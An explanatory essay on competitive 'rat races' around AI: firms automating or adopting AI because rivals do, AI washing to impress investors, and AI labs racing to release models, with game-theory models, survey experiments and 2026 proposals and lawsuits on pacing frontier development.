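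Other economists question whether automation is a dominant strategy. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a company that employs people has to pay them even when business is slow. Automation is therefore most attractive when demand is weak, and widespread automation weakens demand further. The economy can settle either with high demand and people working alongside AI, or with low demand and automated companies. If this is right, companies would want to keep their workers as long as they expected other companies to do the same, and reassuring them of that would matter more than a tax.

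The companies in *The AI Layoff Trap* are also identical. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) adds the erosion of displaced workers' skills. It finds that the right tax stays the same if companies are alike, but that the total loss is larger if some automate more than others.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits during mass layoffs, which would be hard to explain with ordinary models of cost-saving technology. They add that layoffs on the necessary scale have not happened. For now the trap is a coherent possibility, and the calibration gives some reason to think it would be small.

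### Do companies copy their rivals?

In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) tested whether companies respond to their rivals' adoption. They added questions to the Bank of Italy's 2025 business survey, which about 3,080 firms answered. Each firm guessed what share of similar firms used AI or robots, and the average guess was 24.6 percentage points too low. A random half of the firms then learned the actual share, based on the previous year's survey.

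The information raised the share of rivals that firms expected to be using these technologies by 2027 from 19.3 to 27.4 percent. The share of firms planning to use robots rose from 37.6 to 44.3 percent. The share planning to use predictive AI rose by only 2.1 points, and the share planning to use generative AI fell by 0.2 points. Neither change was statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out increases of about 7 and 5 points, respectively. Cullen and colleagues suggest that many firms already planned to adopt AI, and that firms may be slower to follow rivals who are mostly still experimenting with it.

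A follow-up did find an effect for AI. For *Innovation without borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues surveyed 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries in late 2025 and told half of them how many similar firms had invested in AI, both at home and in the EU's three largest economies. The firms that were told planned to put 10.13 percent of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.33 percent for the others. They responded only to domestic rivals. For each additional percentage point of those rivals that a firm expected to invest in AI, it raised AI's share of its own planned investment by 0.57 points. Differences in how the two studies measured plans may explain part of the difference in results. The Italian survey asked how extensively firms planned to use AI, but the analysis counted only whether they planned to use it at all, so it missed any firms that already planned to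 use AI and decided to use more. The European study measured AI's share of planned investment, which can rise at those firms too.

Both experiments measured firms' plans rather than their purchases, and the firms may have been learning from their rivals as well as trying to keep up with them. If rivalry were the reason, firms should respond more strongly in markets with many competitors. Baumann and colleagues found this pattern for AI. In the Italian data on robots, the response was stronger in concentrated markets, but the difference was not statistically significant.

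Even if firms invested purely out of fear of falling behind, this would be a rat race only if much of the extra investment were wasted. Both teams instead think that firms that underestimate their rivals may be investing too little, and they suggest that governments publicize how many firms have adopted the technology. Neither team asked managers whether they would prefer that nobody used it, as Bursztyn and colleagues asked parents.

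### Adopting AI to impress investors

Companies might also adopt AI to show investors that they are well run. This would be the closest parallel to Akerlof's assembly line, with investors in place of the employers who cannot see workers' ability. Capable companies would adopt more AI than they had a use for, because weaker companies would find it too expensive to copy them. Cullen and colleagues mention that firms may publicize their adoption to impress investors or hide it from rivals, but they didn't test either idea.

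The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about what companies say. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) looks for "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI, by comparing Chinese listed companies' AI claims with signs of real investment between 2018 and mid-2025. Share prices rose after exaggerated claims, then fell back within six to twelve months. Short-term investors tended to buy on the claims, while long-term institutions recognized the exaggeration and sold their shares.

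Talk of this kind does little to distinguish strong companies from weak ones, because weak companies can produce it almost as easily. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) uses the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of signaling to argue that generative AI has made an impressive account of a company's technology almost equally easy for every company to write. A company with almost no AI can publish the same claims as a leader in the field, and neither wastes much effort doing so.

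Pressure from investors may lead companies to talk about AI instead of adopting it. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026) attributes AI washing to that pressure and to the fact that outsiders have difficulty checking technical claims. According to the paper, real AI projects also disrupt a company's routines, which discourages companies from starting them. None of this shows that companies buy AI they have no use for in order to look capable.

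*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* recommends that listed companies report their research spending, core patents and pay for AI staff separately, so that investors can check their claims about AI. Companies would then gain less from empty talk. But they would have a new reason to spend on whatever investors could see, and capable companies might have to keep raising that spending until weaker ones could no longer afford to match it.

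## AI labs that race to release models

Companies and households that adopt AI get it from a small number of labs. These labs compete to deploy models, which means releasing them for use by others or inside the lab. A lab that releases a better model first can win customers and attract investment, which pays for computing power and staff. Some labs also want influence over how the technology develops. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI lab Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Anyone who believes this and trusts their own lab more than its rivals has a reason to keep it ahead. To stay ahead, a lab may spend less time testing a model before release, or move people and computing power from safety research to building the next model.

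### When labs release too early or too late

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two labs that each choose between releasing a new AI model now and testing it for one period first. A safe model earns profits while it is on the market. An unsafe one causes a disaster, and the lab pays for part of the damage and withdraws the model. If only one lab releases in the first period and its model proves safe, that lab keeps more than half of the market after the other arrives. This first-mover advantage can come from user data that improve the model, internal models that speed up work on the next one, or customers who find it hard to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits.

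In an example with invented figures, two labs compete for a market worth 100 per period. Their models are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. They have a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, in which case the damages would be 450. A lab that releases now, alone, loses 10 on average in the first period (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 450 = −10). If both labs release, they split this loss. In the second period the market is worth 80 on average. Tests reveal any danger for certain, so a lab that waits never pays damages. The table shows one lab's expected payoff over both periods.

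| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| First mover keeps 75%: release now | 50 | 35 |
| First mover keeps 75%: wait | 40 | 20 |
| First mover keeps 60%: release now | 38 | 35 |
| First mover keeps 60%: wait | 40 | 32 |

When the first mover keeps 75 percent, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better to release now whatever its rival does, so both release and get 35 instead of the 40 they would get by waiting. When the first mover keeps 60 percent, a lab does better to wait if its rival waits and to release if its rival releases. Choi and colleagues attribute this second kind of race to the "fear of missing out". Like the parents who would keep their children off AI if other parents did, these labs would wait if each had a credible assurance that the other would too.

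Similar models make the race worse. A lead in market share matters only if both labs' models turn out to be safe, because if only one is safe, its lab gets the whole market anyway. The more alike the models are, the more likely it is that both are safe when one is.

Competition can also make labs release too late. Suppose that tests revealed nothing, so that only a release could show whether the models were safe, and that the first lab to release kept just 55 percent of the market. A lab would get 34 by releasing alone and 36 by waiting while its rival released. Each would rather let the other go first, and if both waited, neither would ever release. Choi and colleagues find that as the danger rises, labs go from releasing too early to releasing too late, and finally to holding back when that is also best for their joint profits.

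These payoffs leave out users, who gain from a safe AI model, and the public, who bear any damage the lab does not pay for. In the model, a lab without competitors weighs both correctly if it is liable for the right share of the damage. That share is half if users gain as much from a safe AI model as the lab earns. But this liability does not stop two labs from racing, because each can still take market share from the other.

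The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarizes a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which labs divide their resources between speed and safety. As more labs join the race to artificial general intelligence, each puts a larger share into speed. Restricting labs' resources doesn't always help. When there are few labs, giving them more can make the race safer, because they can then work on both speed and safety.

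Labs in this model may keep racing even when they expect the race to do them more harm than good. Suppose two labs are already racing, with a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe in which every lab would lose 1,000, including any that stayed out. If a third lab joins, it raises the chance to 11 percent but can expect to win 30. Its expected payoff is 30 − 110 = −80 if it joins and −100 if it stays out, so it joins. It would still prefer that nobody raced, which would leave it with 0.

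### People and language models in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online as rival companies. Of the 471 people they recruited, 340 finished. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 unit per round if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player earned 0.6.

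From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The race was expected to last nine rounds, over which two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average 61 if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent. Only the two riskier versions resemble a rat race, because in the 10 percent version players lose nothing on average by both choosing Unsafe. In all three versions, players had a strong temptation to choose Unsafe against a rival who always chose Safe. One Unsafe round was enough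 to win, and even in the riskiest version it raised a player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time in each of the other groups. The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that players' general attitude to risk would help to predict their choices.

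The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about twice as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were behind tended to be less likely to choose it again. The setbacks in this game also hurt only the winner, whereas a disaster caused by an AI model could hurt everyone.

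In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. The models' share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17 to 83 percent, compared with 56 percent for people. The researchers also tested a smaller model that could recite the rules but often lost track of the race, so a language model's choices in this game are weak evidence of how it weighs speed against safety.

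### Would the labs rather slow down?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, somebody asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

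Several proposals followed for pacing, a deliberate, shared limit on how fast labs develop or release more capable models. In July 2026, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that urges the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. More than 1,300 people had signed it by September. That month, Amodei called for slowing down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

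In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. At the end of November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026).

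Leads are also short, as one would expect in a rat race. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. About a week later, the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. A lab that cuts its testing short to lead for a week sacrifices a lot for a small gain. But short leads also weaken the reason to hurry. If customers switch to whichever model is best, the first lab to release keeps little of its advantage, and the labs are closer to the 60 percent case in the table, where an assurance could be enough to slow them down.

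The labs' work is much less wasteful than the extra speed on Akerlof's assembly line, because each release gives users a more capable model, whichever lab is ahead. If the labs agreed to slow down together, users would get these models later, so they might lose even if the agreement suited every lab. The race more plausibly causes waste by reducing safety, and much of that loss would fall on people outside the labs.

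Some labs gain from the race as well. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and has had two profitable quarters in a row. When 40 percent of the workers on a line are able, those workers do better with the race than without it, and a lab in Anthropic's position may resemble them.

Alexander himself doubts that most technologies are races. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he gives electricity as an example. It made Thomas Edison rich but did not change the balance of power between countries, and today every developed country has it. He finds the same with cars and computers. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where a country two years behind has something only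 slightly worse. The exception would be an AI that improved itself so fast that a six-month lead became overwhelming overnight.

Alexander was answering people who oppose any delay because China might win. His argument is about one country gaining lasting dominance over others, but companies can have good reasons to race without that prospect, as Edison did. They can also be in a rat race when being first brings no lasting advantage, and more of their effort to be first is then wasted. Alexander's exception matters more for the labs, because a lab that uses its best model to build the next one can turn a small lead into a larger one. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would slow that process.

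### Do calls for pacing serve the labs?

Lab leaders may also have self-interested reasons for wanting everyone to slow down. A limit on progress could keep the leading lab ahead, and rules that are expensive to follow could keep out new competitors. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Other critics warn that government intervention would mostly protect the profits of established labs. Amodei's November proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

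Amodei answers that commercial incentives can make the dangers worse, and that safety depends on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. His November plan would let the government stop them, which partly addresses Karpf's objection to self-regulation. The essay also describes steps that Anthropic has already taken voluntarily.

Every contestant in a rat race benefits from mutual restraint, so a lab's self-interest in supporting rules doesn't settle the matter. Bueno de Mesquita notes of his own model that labs may support common rules because the rules relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety. A more useful question is whom each rule would burden. A waiting period before a much stronger model can help build its successor would apply first to the lab with the strongest model, so it would burden a leader such as Anthropic more than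 its followers. Large labs can afford mandatory assessments and outside testing more easily than newcomers can, so the critics have a better case about those rules.

### What would make pacing last?

A contract like the one Ricón proposed for fish farms would suit labs better than families bidding for houses, since few companies can afford to train the most capable models. An agreement among American labs would still leave out Chinese labs, which is one reason the July letter calls for an international effort. Checking what each lab does would also be hard.

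In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two labs that care only about profit would limit their speed without a government to make them. Each lab chooses its speed at every moment. Safety research advances at a fraction g of a lab's top speed. Once the leading lab gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can strike at any time and end both labs' profits. Until a disaster strikes, a lab's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

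In the simplest version, the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing cannot last. If λ is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing cannot last, because a lab gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. Between these thresholds, either can last. For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

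The middle range resembles a rat race. Both labs would earn more by pacing together, but neither gains by slowing down while the other races. Below that range, the labs would rather race even if they could sign a binding agreement to pace. The public might still want them to stop racing, because the labs in this model count only their own lost profits.

In the middle range, each lab can keep to a safe pace for as long as it sees the other doing so, and start racing if the other speeds up. But if outsiders learn of a model only when the lab releases it, a lab can race in secret and build a lead that its rival notices too late. Pacing then lasts only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short enough. The longest delay that pacing can survive depends on the danger, since a lab that cheats also risks its own profits. With the figures above and a discount rate of 3, that delay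 is about seven times as long when λ is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators who work inside the labs, such as staff from the research organization METR, could shorten the delay in detecting models by tracking them before release.

Labs may keep racing even when they can see what their rivals do. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a lab that stops cannot start again, so each would rather wait for the other to stop first. A lab loses less by waiting if it will learn sooner that its rival has stopped. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore make an early stop less likely, although very fast monitoring makes it possible again. The labs also need some trust, because if each thinks the other is too likely never to stop, neither stops and disaster is certain.

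Competition law is a further obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back products that customers want. The Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on September 18, 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs can pace themselves without a contract, because each lab slows down when it sees that the other has. But if a court decides that public statements are enough to prove an agreement, labs will find it risky even to announce that they would slow down if others did, and will have more reason to ask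 for a law that sets the pace for all of them.
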